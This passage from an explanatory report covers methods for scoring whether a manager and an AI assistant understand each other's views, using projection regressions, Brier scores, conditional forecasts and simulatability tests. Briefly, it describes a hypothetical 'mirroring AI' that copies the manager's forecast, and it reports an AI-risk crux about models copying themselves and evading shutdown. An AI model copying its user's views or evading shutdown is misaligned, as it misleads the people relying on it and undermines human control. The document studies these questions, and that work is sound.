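Cronbach's algebra has a consequence that can look wrong at first. Guessing the typical answer for everybody can beat an honest attempt to tell people apart. Let $s_x$ be the spread (standard deviation) of people's real answers, $s_g$ the spread of the guesses, and $r$ the correlation between the two. Ignoring any error in the overall level, the average squared error is

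$$s_g^2 + s_x^2 - 2\,r\,s_g s_x$$

which is smallest when $s_g = r\,s_x$. Cronbach's illustration is a teacher estimating pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of 16. Say the teacher's estimates correlate 0.4 with the real scores. If they spread as widely as the real scores do, the typical error is about 17.5 points. If the teacher gives every pupil the average, it is 16. Only a teacher who shrinks the estimates, to a standard deviation of 6.4, gets any benefit from knowing the pupils, and the typical error is then 14.7.

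An assistant that knows something real about the manager can therefore score worse than a crude guess about managers in general, just because it makes her sound more distinctive than its evidence supports. This is a reason to measure how well its guesses track her views as well as how far they miss.

A small data set in the report illustrates the same point for human judges. Eight applicants for interviewing jobs interviewed each other and predicted how each partner would answer eight questions, such as how at ease the partner had felt. They were good at predicting which questions would get higher answers (a correlation of about 0.7), but generally poor at predicting which person would score higher on a given question. Some seemed reliably better than others at judging individuals, with a consistency of 0.73 from item to item. But the judges differed consistently in how widely they spread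 their guesses (0.79), and much less consistently in how well they could tell who would score higher (0.18). Cronbach rightly treats the numbers as an illustration, since there were only eight people.

Kenny's glossary names the two kinds of knowledge. *Normative accuracy* is how well a judge's impressions match the average person, and *distinctive accuracy* is how well they match the particular person being judged, once the average is accounted for. Normative accuracy is real knowledge and may help an assistant explain things sensibly to a manager it has never met, but it doesn't show that the assistant understands that particular manager.

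The colleague can measure it with a *typical-person baseline*. A fresh copy of the assistant, with the company's data but no information about this manager, guesses what a manager in her position would say to each of the ten claims. Suppose the copy gets 5 of the 7 agreed items and 2 of the 3 disagreement items right. Averaging the two rates gives 69%. The assistant that knows her scored 76%, so everything it had learned about her added only 7 points, none of them from the disagreement items.

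The manager's predictions also need a baseline, since she may predict the assistant's answers from a general idea of what chatbots say. Someone who has the same company data but has never used this assistant could make the baseline predictions.

### The truth and bias model

Sorting items into "agreed" and "disagreement" loses information when the answers are probabilities. If the manager says 30% and the assistant 70%, they disagree more than if she says 45% and it says 55%, but both items go in the same group. Tessa West and David Kenny's *truth and bias model*, published in 2011, uses the full numbers. It treats each guess as depending on the other person's real view and on something else that may distort the guess. For projection, the possible distortion comes from the guesser's own view.

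To estimate the two pulls, one fits a regression, meaning that one looks for the weights that bring a formula as close as possible to the guesses. Let $G$ be the assistant's guess of the manager's view on an item, $M$ her real view and $A$ the assistant's own view. Bars mark averages over all the items:

$$G - \bar{M} = c + t\,(M - \bar{M}) + b\,(A - \bar{A}) + \text{error}$$

The weight $t$ measures how much the assistant's reading of her depends on what she actually thinks, and $b$ measures how much it depends on the assistant's own view. An assistant that reads her perfectly has $t = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0$. An assistant that only projects its own view onto her has $t = 0$ and $b = 1$.

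The subtractions are called centring. West and Kenny subtract the average *real* view from both the guesses and the real views, and they subtract the average of the guesser's own views from those views. The constant $c$ then equals the average guess minus the average real view, so it shows whether the guesses are too high or too low overall.

Here are five claims on which both sides gave probabilities. The first is the April question from the record.

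| Claim | Manager's real view | Assistant's own view | Assistant's guess of her view |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 4% of fixed-price subscribers cancelled in April | 30% | 70% | 35% |
| A $4 voucher would bring back one leaver in ten | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| Cancellations will rise again in the July holidays | 70% | 70% | 63% |
| The new recipes put off more than one leaver in ten | 20% | 10% | 16% |
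| Families have cancelled more often than people living alone | 50% | 60% | 47% |
| *Average* | *50%* | *50%* | *45%* |

The regression gives $t = 0.7$, $b = 0.2$ and $c = -5$ points. For the April question the formula reads

$$50 - 5 + 0.7\,(30 - 50) + 0.2\,(70 - 50) = 35$$

and the other four rows work out exactly too, because the guesses are made up to fit. Real ones would scatter, and five items would be far too few to estimate three numbers.

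The assistant's guesses mostly follow the manager's real views and, to a lesser extent, its own, and they are 5 points too low on average. Without centring, the constant would describe an imaginary item to which both sides give a probability of zero, so it would come out as 0 and the 5-point shortfall would be easy to miss.

The colleague should fit both pulls at once, because fitting either one alone overstates it. Relating the guesses to the manager's real views alone would give a weight of about 0.77, of which 0.07 comes from projection. On these five items the assistant's views tend to rise and fall with hers, so a guess that leans towards the assistant's own view also leans a little towards hers. Fitting the assistant's own view alone would give a weight of 0.44, more than twice the real pull.

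The assistant may be unsure and keep its guesses close to the middle, as Cronbach's teacher should, so a weight of 0.7 doesn't mean it has misunderstood 30% of what she thinks. To tell uncertainty from misunderstanding, one would have to look at how the weight changes as the assistant learns more about her.

In *Accuracy and bias in the perception of the partner in a close relationship*, Kenny and Acitelli (2001) used an earlier version of this kind of analysis to measure accuracy and bias together in 238 dating and married couples. Assumed similarity was one of the main biases they measured. They found both accuracy and bias, but the bias effects were considerably stronger, especially for questions about the relationship itself. These couples had plenty of opportunity to learn what their partners thought, so a manager who has used an assistant for a few weeks may well be guessing from her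 own opinions most of the time, and a raw score might not reveal it.

### Is projection a mistake?

Kenny and Acitelli add that a bias can sometimes lead to accuracy. In a history of the subject, Kenny (2021) describes a 1931 survey in which students who admitted cheating in exams thought cheating was much more common than other students did. In the 1970s psychologists called this the "false consensus" effect. Later, Robyn Dawes, and then Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement, showed that assuming others are like oneself can make a person's predictions more accurate. If two sides agree on seven of the ten claims, one's own answer is decent evidence of the other's, and someone with no other information should use it.

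A positive $b$ measures how much of the guess came from the assistant's own opinion, which is the part that will fail when the assistant and the manager disagree. It isn't necessarily an error of reasoning, so it would be wrong to subtract points for it automatically. An assistant with good information about the manager should need to rely less on its own opinion.

None of the human figures is suitable as a standard amount of projection to deduct from everybody's score, because projection varies a great deal with who the other person is. A meta-analysis by Kenny and West found an average correlation of 0.25 between how people see themselves and how they see one other person. In Kenny's reanalysis of a study of smokers and nonsmokers, the correlation was 0.77 when people judged members of their own group and 0.12 when they judged the other group. These results don't show whether a manager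 treats an AI assistant as a member of her own group, so the company has to estimate $b$ from its own record, separately for each direction.

The regression can also account for how a typical manager would answer. If the colleague asks several managers the same questions, their average answer to each can be added as a third predictor. The weight on this manager's real view then reflects distinctive accuracy, while the weight on the average reflects normative accuracy.

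### Where the regression fails

The regression can separate the two pulls only if the manager's and the assistant's own views differ enough. Suppose they gave identical probabilities on every item, and the assistant's guesses were 0.9 times those probabilities. Any pair of weights that adds up to 0.9 would fit perfectly, including 0.9 and 0 or 0 and 0.9, so the data could not show whether the assistant understood her or was projecting.

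Near-identical views are almost as bad, because the uncertainty in each weight grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two sides' own views. In the five-item table $r$ is about 0.35, which makes the uncertainty only 7% larger than with unrelated views. At a correlation of 0.95 it would be more than three times as large, and the same is true near $-0.95$, when the two sides reliably take opposite positions. A good set of items therefore includes some on which they agree and some on which they differ in each direction, and the colleague should report $r$ next to the weights.

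An error that is harder to notice occurs when the assistant's recorded own view has already absorbed the manager's. Suppose the colleague carelessly asked for the assistant's own view after it had read the manager's emails, and it had moved halfway towards her view on every item. On the April question, it would now say 50% instead of 70%. Its guesses about her would be the same as before, but rewriting the formula in terms of the contaminated views changes the weights from 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.4. The assistant would appear to project twice as much, even though it understands her exactly as well as before.

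If the assistant fully adopts the person's view, the score can't separate understanding from agreement. Splitting the items into agreements and disagreements doesn't help, because no disagreements remain. No statistical correction can recover the assistant's original view afterwards.

Unsteady answers also distort the score somewhat. If the manager's recorded views are noisy, the weight on them is too small, and some of it can shift to the assistant's own view when the two views are correlated. On yes-or-no items, noise creates false disagreements. If she changes her mind from day to day, the same item may count as a disagreement on Monday but not on Friday. Dropping items on which either side has no settled view removes the worst cases.

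### What to report

The colleague should report a few numbers for each direction, because no single number covers all of this. In the example below, both sides guess right on eight of the ten claims.

| Result on the ten held-out claims | Assistant about the manager | Manager about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all items | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right on agreed items | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
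| Right on disagreement items | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Average of the two groups | 76% | 67% |
| Same average for the typical-person baseline | 69% | 52% |

The raw scores are equal, but the manager missed two of the three disagreements, and her guesses are close to what projection alone would produce. However, she beat her baseline by more than the assistant beat its own, so her guesses may rely less on general knowledge and more on what this assistant has told her. Ten items are too few to confirm this.

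For items with probabilities, the report should also give the two weights, the constant and the correlation between the person's and the AI's own views. It should include the agreement rate (here 70%) because readers need it to interpret the other figures, but that rate should not count toward the score.

Shared understanding has to run both ways, so it's better not to average the two columns, because a very perceptive assistant could make up for a manager who has no idea what it thinks. The colleague can instead count the items on which *both* guesses were right. If each side is right on eight of ten items, both could be right on anywhere from six to eight. Suppose both are right on seven, made up of six agreed items and only one of the three disagreement items. The low score on the disagreement items is the one to worry about.

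It is also a very uncertain figure. Someone flipping a coin gets at least two of three disagreement items right half the time. With thirty items, a coin-flipper gets twenty or more right only about one time in twenty, so a score of two in three is some evidence of more than guessing. Brown's study of college students shows how unstable short measures can be. When the same 100 students answered again two years later, an index of agreement built from three comparisons correlated only 0.20 with its earlier value, against 0.50 for one built from twelve. Brown thinks unreliable measurement explains the gap better than changes in the students, though some had no doubt changed. A company that can write only ten items for one manager should pool results from many managers before it concludes anything about the assistant.

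## Forecasting events and scoring against what happens

None of the scores so far depends on why subscribers really leave. If the manager and the assistant both forecast an event that the company can later check, each forecast can be scored against what happened. An assistant that repeats the manager's forecast gets the same score she does, with nothing added for agreeing.

### Scoring a probability

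A single event can't prove a forecast of 30% right or wrong, but the colleague can score it by how much probability it gave to what happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$(p - o)^2$$

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the Brier score to meteorology, where Brier introduced it in 1950. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. On one regularly updated set of questions, the general public averages 0.121 and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, average 0.096.

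The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but reports $p$. The first line below gives the Brier score it should expect, and the second gives the slope of the logarithmic score it should expect:

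$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

$$\frac{d}{dp}\Big[-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)\Big] = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

In the first line, only $(p-q)^2$ depends on the report $p$, and it is smallest when $p = q$. In the second, the slope is negative when $p < q$ and positive when $p > q$, so the expected score is again lowest at $p = q$.

Some natural-looking scores don't have this property. If the colleague used the plain difference between forecast and outcome, a lower score would be better. An assistant that believed an event had a 30% chance would then expect a score of 0.42 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%, so it would do better by exaggerating.

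The choice between the two proper scores matters mostly for rare events. If something happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who said 0% would get an infinite logarithmic score. For the meal-box company, where most probabilities are between 10% and 90%, the Brier score is easier to read.

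A proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster wants a good score and nothing else. A manager who has promised her board that a price cut will work may forecast an 80% chance of success whatever she believes. Using such scores as training rewards raises further problems, discussed later.

### One forecast and three results

Suppose the colleague privately asks the manager and the assistant how likely a 10% price cut is to reduce monthly cancellations from 1,000 to 800 or fewer. The manager says 0.8 and the assistant says 0.3. Each also guesses the other's forecast. The company cuts the price, and 930 people cancel the next month, so the event does not happen. The table also includes an AI that reads the manager's forecast and repeats it.

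| | Forecast | Truth: Brier score | Agreement: gap from the manager's forecast | Understanding: squared error of its guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.8 | 0.64 | – | 0.09 (guessed 0.6 for the assistant) |
| Assistant | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.01 (guessed 0.7 for the manager) |
| Mirroring AI | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 (copied 0.8) |

The assistant was closer to the truth and understood the manager better than she understood it. If either had assumed that the other's view matched their own, the squared error of that guess would have been 0.25. The manager's error was smaller, so she did know something about the assistant's view.

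The mirroring AI agrees fully with the manager and can state her forecast exactly, because it has just read it. The event exposes it only because she was wrong. Had the price cut worked, the mirroring AI would have scored 0.04 and the honest assistant 0.49. Suppose 30% really is the right probability for ten separate events, and the manager says 80% each time. The mirroring AI would still get a better total score than the honest assistant about one time in twenty, so the company needs a run of forecasts. If the manager is the better forecaster, copying her improves an AI's Brier score, and no number of events will reveal the copying. The company should therefore collect the assistant's forecasts before the assistant sees hers.

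### Conditional forecasts

A forecast question can also be conditional, such as "If we go back to the old courier, will cancellations fall by a fifth?" Suppose the manager puts the probability at 25% and the assistant puts it at 75%. Comparing these numbers with their forecasts for the price cut shows how each would spend the budget and how strongly each prefers that choice.

Conditional forecasts can also identify the question a disagreement depends on, often called a *crux*. For example, the manager thinks it 30% likely that more than 4% of the fixed-price subscribers cancelled in April, and the assistant thinks it 70% likely. The colleague now asks both what they would think about the price cut if more than 4% had cancelled, and what they would think if not.

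| Chance that the price cut works | Manager | Assistant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| If more than 4% of the fixed-price subscribers left | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| If 4% or fewer left | 95% | 65% | 30 points |

The answers are consistent, because each side's forecast in the first row equals the average of its two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely it thinks each case is. The gap shrinks to 30 points whatever the April figures show. So 20 of the 50 points come from disagreement about whether people left without a price rise, and the other 30 must come from something else, perhaps disagreement about whether people who are already annoyed will notice a discount.

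A question can be informative without being a useful crux. For example, if learning that a rival is offering a free month would lower both forecasts by ten points, the forecasts would still be as far apart as before.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why, and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

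The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp, where they summarised each other's views. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers then collected quick forecasts on 33 questions and more careful ones on four.

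In a final survey, participants wrote the three best arguments for each side. The concerned group's summaries of the skeptics' case closely resembled what the skeptics wrote themselves: killing everyone is hard, many things would have to go wrong, and the case for worry is mostly theoretical. The skeptics also summarized the other side well, except that they were much more likely than the concerned group to list the need for caution about unlikely but extreme dangers as a strong argument for concern.

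The researchers concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement. This seems reasonable, but they compared summaries without scoring them, and some participants complained that the other camp misunderstood them. A summary also leaves out how much weight the other side gives to an argument. Asking each side to guess the other's forecast would test whether they understand that weight. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier tournament, strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, as they would if they projected their own views onto others.

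Views hardly converged. The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even some of this movement had little to do with the discussions, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI. Judged by agreement, the eight weeks would have been a near-total failure.

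Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by two measures. The *value of information* is how much one person's forecast would change, on average, if they learned the answer. The *value of discrimination* is how much learning the answer would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. The researchers calculated both with logarithms because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%.

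The best crux was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. In a typical pair, the concerned participant's forecast would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% if the answer was yes and fall to 19.4% if it was no. The skeptic's forecast would stay at about 0.2% either way. A yes would widen the gap between them, but both thought a no more likely, so the gap would shrink by about 5% on average.

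Some popular topics were poor cruxes. Whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median person in either camp. Among questions due by 2030, each camp would learn most from finding out whether people it already trusted had changed their minds. Those people were five AI safety researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the skeptics. If the safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median skeptic's view wouldn't change.

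The two groups were much closer on a longer timescale. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. A large part of the disagreement was about timing, which could not be seen from the original question.

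Scientists who can run an experiment may not have to wait so long. In Mellers, Yuan and colleagues' *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), two camps of psychologists used language models to organise their claims and suggest experiments on how people estimate the share of minority faces in a display. Once the camps had results as well as arguments to consider, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the AI helped.

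### Forecasting together with a language model

People can move towards an AI's opinion much faster than those two camps moved towards each other, and this may or may not make them more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) measured both the movement and the accuracy, though on questions that already had a correct answer. After people talked with a language model, the probability they put on the model's guess rose from 0.53 to 0.81. The probability they put on the correct answer rose less, from 0.52 to 0.75, and the share of answers they got right rose from 56% to 69%.

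In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave people forecasting real events either an assistant designed to forecast well or one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). Both assistants improved people's accuracy, by 24% to 28% over a control group. Without one question that had an outsized effect on this result, the gains were 41% for the assistant designed to forecast well and 29% for the overconfident one. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the assistants made people's forecasts more alike.

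The deliberately poor adviser helped a surprising amount. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't show why, so people may have benefited from the assistant's facts or just from thinking for longer.

How people use an AI may greatly affect how well they forecast. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), small teams forecast live questions from a betting market, with each member entering an individual forecast. On the usual Brier scale, where lower is better, people without AI scored 0.147 and the four models averaged 0.055. Among people with AI, the 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104. Nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 0.317, worse than answering 50% to everything. Another nine reasoned back and forth with it and scored 0.038.

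This fits the idea that engaging with an AI's reasons is more useful than copying its answers or seeking reassurance. But Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, based on how they had worked, and the last group also scored higher on curiosity, humility and perspective-taking, so its members might have done well with any method. The study is a pilot, and it provides evidence on accuracy but not on convergence, because it doesn't report how far each person moved towards the model.

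To separate the two, one can ask how far people moved towards the AI beyond what the truth would explain. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, did this for 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared. He fitted

$$\text{after} - \text{before} = c + t\,(\text{outcome} - \text{before}) + a\,(\text{AI} - \text{before}) + \text{error}$$

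where "before" and "after" are the site's combined forecasts, and "AI" is what language models said about the same questions. The weight $t$ measures movement towards what happened, and $a$ measures any additional pull towards the models.

The site's forecasts shifted in the models' direction, but most of that shift was movement towards the truth. The additional pull towards the models was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting a pull that small, and it didn't record who had used a model, so it can't establish whether the additional pull was real.

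The same regression would work for the manager. If she starts at 0.8, talks to an assistant whose forecast is 0.3 and moves to 0.6, and the price cut then fails, she has moved towards both the truth and the assistant. The colleague needs many events, including some on which the assistant was wrong, to tell the two effects apart. A second AI may not help much as a neutral judge, since Spiro also found that the errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77.

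### Joint forecasts

After the talk, the colleague can also ask the pair for a single *joint forecast*. The joint forecast should at least beat the average of their private ones, which the company can have without any discussion. For private forecasts $p_1$ and $p_2$, the Brier score of the average is

$$\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}-o\right)^2 = \frac{(p_1-o)^2+(p_2-o)^2}{2} - \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4}$$

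The first term on the right is the average of their two scores, and the second is the improvement that comes from their disagreement. For the price cut, the manager's and the assistant's scores average 0.365, but their averaged forecast of 0.55 scores about 0.30. With the mirroring AI there is no disagreement, so the averaged forecast stays at 0.8 and scores 0.64.

When two forecasters disagree, their average can still be less accurate than the better forecaster, and here the assistant alone would have scored 0.09. But nobody knew in advance which forecaster to trust. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and language models were more accurate than groups of either alone. The people were individually less accurate than the models but more varied.

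Letting the AI see the person's forecast first can waste some of this variety. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate when they saw the median human forecast, but simply averaging their original forecasts with the human ones would have been more accurate still. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found no measurable gain from showing models the human forecast. Both results favour collecting private forecasts before combining them.

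### Where forecasts mislead, and what to do about it

A forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons. If the price cut failed only because a rival offered a free month, the assistant would score 0.09 even if it was wrong about the courier. Good forecasts may not need an explanation. *Forecasts are not enough* gives the example of someone who predicts large earthquakes in Chile from how many there were in the past century. He may well forecast better than a geologist who understands the tectonic plates but doesn't know the dates of past earthquakes, yet he would have no idea how to make earthquakes rarer. The manager wants to change the cancellation rate, so the geologist's kind of knowledge matters more to her.

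The best remedy is to ask for forecasts of the steps in between. If late boxes make people cancel, subscribers whose boxes came late should cancel more often than other subscribers. The colleague should also score a simple forecaster that always predicts last month's rate, and give the assistant credit only for improving on it.

Different causal accounts can also lead to the same forecast. If the company undid both changes at once, the manager and the assistant would both expect cancellations to fall, so the result couldn't show which account was better. The colleague can avoid this by choosing events for which the two accounts give different forecasts, as they do for the April figures. If no such event is coming up, the colleague can ask about altered cases instead, which is the next method.

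Outcomes may arrive too late to be useful. A crux that can be checked early helps, and the meal-box company has an unusually good one because it can look up the April figures today. But early questions may settle only a little of the disagreement. In the AI risk study, no question due by 2030 was expected to close much of a gap in forecasts about 2100. The guesses about each other's forecasts can be scored without waiting for the outcome, so the company can report on understanding long before it knows which forecast was more accurate.

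The hardest case is a condition that never occurs. If the manager cuts the price and keeps the new courier, nobody can score the forecasts about the old courier. The forecasts can also mislead her before she decides, because a condition is evidence about what caused it. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion if the United States paused the training of advanced AI models by law, and 8% if it didn't. The model's reasoning was that only a severe shock could lead to such a law and that the same shock would make a disaster more likely, not that the pause itself would cause one.

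FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, suggests asking about effects only when one identifiable person supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. It bases this advice on practical experience and reports no test against outcomes. The manager's choice meets most of these conditions, and the colleague can word the question to exclude the rest of the problem: "If the company went back to the old courier on 1 June, *whatever the May figures show*, would cancellations fall by a fifth?"

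Assigning the remedies to districts at random solves both problems. The company could cut the price in half of its districts, bring back the old courier in most of the others, and leave a few unchanged to show what would have happened without either remedy. If the two remedies cost about the same, this costs no more than applying one everywhere. The company can then score both conditional forecasts, and because the assignment is random, knowing which remedy a district received gives no information about its market.

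## Predicting what the other would say

The colleague can't score a forecast of next month's cancellations until next month, but can test understanding sooner by changing one fact in the case and asking each side what the other would now say. For example, the colleague could ask the person what the assistant would name as the main cause of the extra cancellations if the price had gone up in March but late deliveries had stayed at 5%. Nobody knows what subscribers would have done in that case, but the colleague can give the assistant the altered figures and compare its answer with the person's prediction.

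*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a system's answers, usually after some details of a case are changed. Changing the details tests whether the manager knows the assistant's reasons as well as its conclusion. If she remembers only that it blames the courier, she will predict the same answer whatever changes, but if she knows it blames the courier because late boxes tripled, she will expect it to drop that explanation in a case where lateness stays at 5%.

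### Generality and precision

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test of the explanations that language models write. They call the test *counterfactual simulatability*. In their opening example, GPT-4 says it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explains that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it says pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation is sensible but misleads readers about what GPT-4 would say.

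The test has three steps. A language model writes altered questions that the explanation seems to bear on. A person reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and infers the model's answer to each altered question, or says that they can't. The researchers then put the altered questions to the model. Let $C$ be the set of altered questions for which the person could infer an answer, $h(x)$ the inferred answer to question $x$, and $M(x)$ the model's real one. Then

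$$\text{precision} = \text{share of } C \text{ for which } h(x) = M(x)$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between two questions in } C$$

The similarity between cases can be measured by the overlap in their words, for example. Suppose the assistant explains that late boxes tripled and that people cancel when dinner doesn't arrive. The colleague writes five altered cases, and the manager can infer an answer to four. The assistant answers three of those as she expected, so the precision is 75%. If the five cases had differed only in the size of the price rise ($44, $45, $46 and so on), the precision might have been 100%, but the generality would have been close to zero. Both measures are needed, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between them.

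People disagree about what an explanation allows them to infer. If a model compares the lifespans of monkeys and humans, for example, only some annotators thought a reader could infer what it would say about turtles and sharks. The researchers therefore asked whether the explanation, together with common sense, *entails* an answer. Even then, annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

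Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Precision, the share of people's predictions from an explanation that matched the model's actual answers, was between 77% and 84%. When the models had to defend an answer they had not chosen, precision fell to 38%, so the test can at least detect bad explanations. But precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. So when a manager calls an assistant's explanation clear, that is little evidence that she can predict what it would say.

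### Predict the AI's answer, not the right one

People taking this test will be tempted to give the correct answer rather than predict the model's. Chen and colleagues tell them to follow the model's reasoning even when it is wrong. If the model has claimed that an elephant weighs one pound, the right prediction is that it will expect a tiger to beat an elephant. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) puts the same instruction under a heading that begins "Very important".

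An AI that is usually right is easy to predict for anyone who knows the subject. On StrategyQA, the models Chen and colleagues tested were right 75.9% of the time, so a person who ignored every explanation and always gave the correct answer would have matched about 76% of the models' answers. Average precision was 79.8%. The comparison is rough, since the altered questions may be easier or harder than the originals, and precision leaves out questions whose answers nobody could infer. Still, most of a score near 80% could come from general knowledge.

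Many of the altered cases about the meal-box company have no known right answer, so the manager is more likely to project her own opinion onto the AI. The colleague can correct for this as before, by calculating the manager's accuracy separately for items where she and the AI agree and items where they disagree, then averaging the two.

### How much an explanation adds

To find out what the manager learned from an explanation, the colleague needs to know how well she could predict without it. Hong and Roth use a two-phase test, which they take from earlier work by Hase and Bansal among others. In the first phase, the participant sees a question, the AI's answer and an altered question, and predicts the AI's next answer. In the second, the participant also sees the AI's explanation. The gain is the difference in accuracy:

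$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

Hong and Roth chose 50 StrategyQA questions and altered each in seven ways. Three language models each wrote one version freely, and the other four versions followed rules. One rule reverses an assumption, so "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about a France that has a president instead of a king. Twenty-eight student volunteers, most of whom used language models often, predicted GPT-4's answers.

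| Kind of altered question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "All" changed to "some", and similar | 82% | 84% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| All kinds together | 61.4% | 63.4% |

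Accuracy rose by two percentage points, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Each kind of question contributed 100 predictions per phase, so the overall gain is about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. The data are stronger evidence that explanations make people feel they can predict the model than that explanations help them do so, which is what Hong and Roth conclude.

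The volunteers' written reasons suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the altered question, but could distract when they didn't. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's answer.

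Hong and Roth also ran the test with language models making the predictions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by about 15 for GPT-4.1, the stronger model, which predicted better to begin with. The models could decline to guess, which was counted as a mistake, while the volunteers had to choose. This difference may partly explain why the models' gains look far larger than the volunteers'.

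This makes a large difference. In one typical condition, without an explanation, the weaker judge guessed on 57% of questions and was right on 84% of those, or 48% of all questions. With the explanation, it guessed on 91% and was right on 88% of those, or 81% of all questions. If its accuracy when guessing had stayed at 84%, it would still have been right on 77% of all questions, so nearly nine tenths of the gain came from guessing more often. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined to guess, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

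A judge model can't simply replace the manager either. Hong and Roth's judge matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but that was on a strict entailment task.

Predictors also tend to *anchor*, expecting the AI to repeat its first answer. Hong and Roth measured this in the judge models. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, explanations made the judges 20 to 30 points less likely to repeat it on questions that language models had written freely, but the effect was usually much smaller on rule-based questions. Hong and Roth treat repeating a wrong answer as clearly undesirable. That seems too strong, because a model that is wrong about elephants may still be wrong about them in the next question, making the repeated answer the correct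 prediction.

The colleague can deal with anchoring by running the altered cases through the assistant first and choosing equal numbers where its answer changes and where it doesn't. A manager who always predicts the same answer as before will then score 50%. Half of the managers in a larger trial should also get a second look without an explanation, since people may improve just by thinking about a question twice.

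### Editing the prompt and running it again

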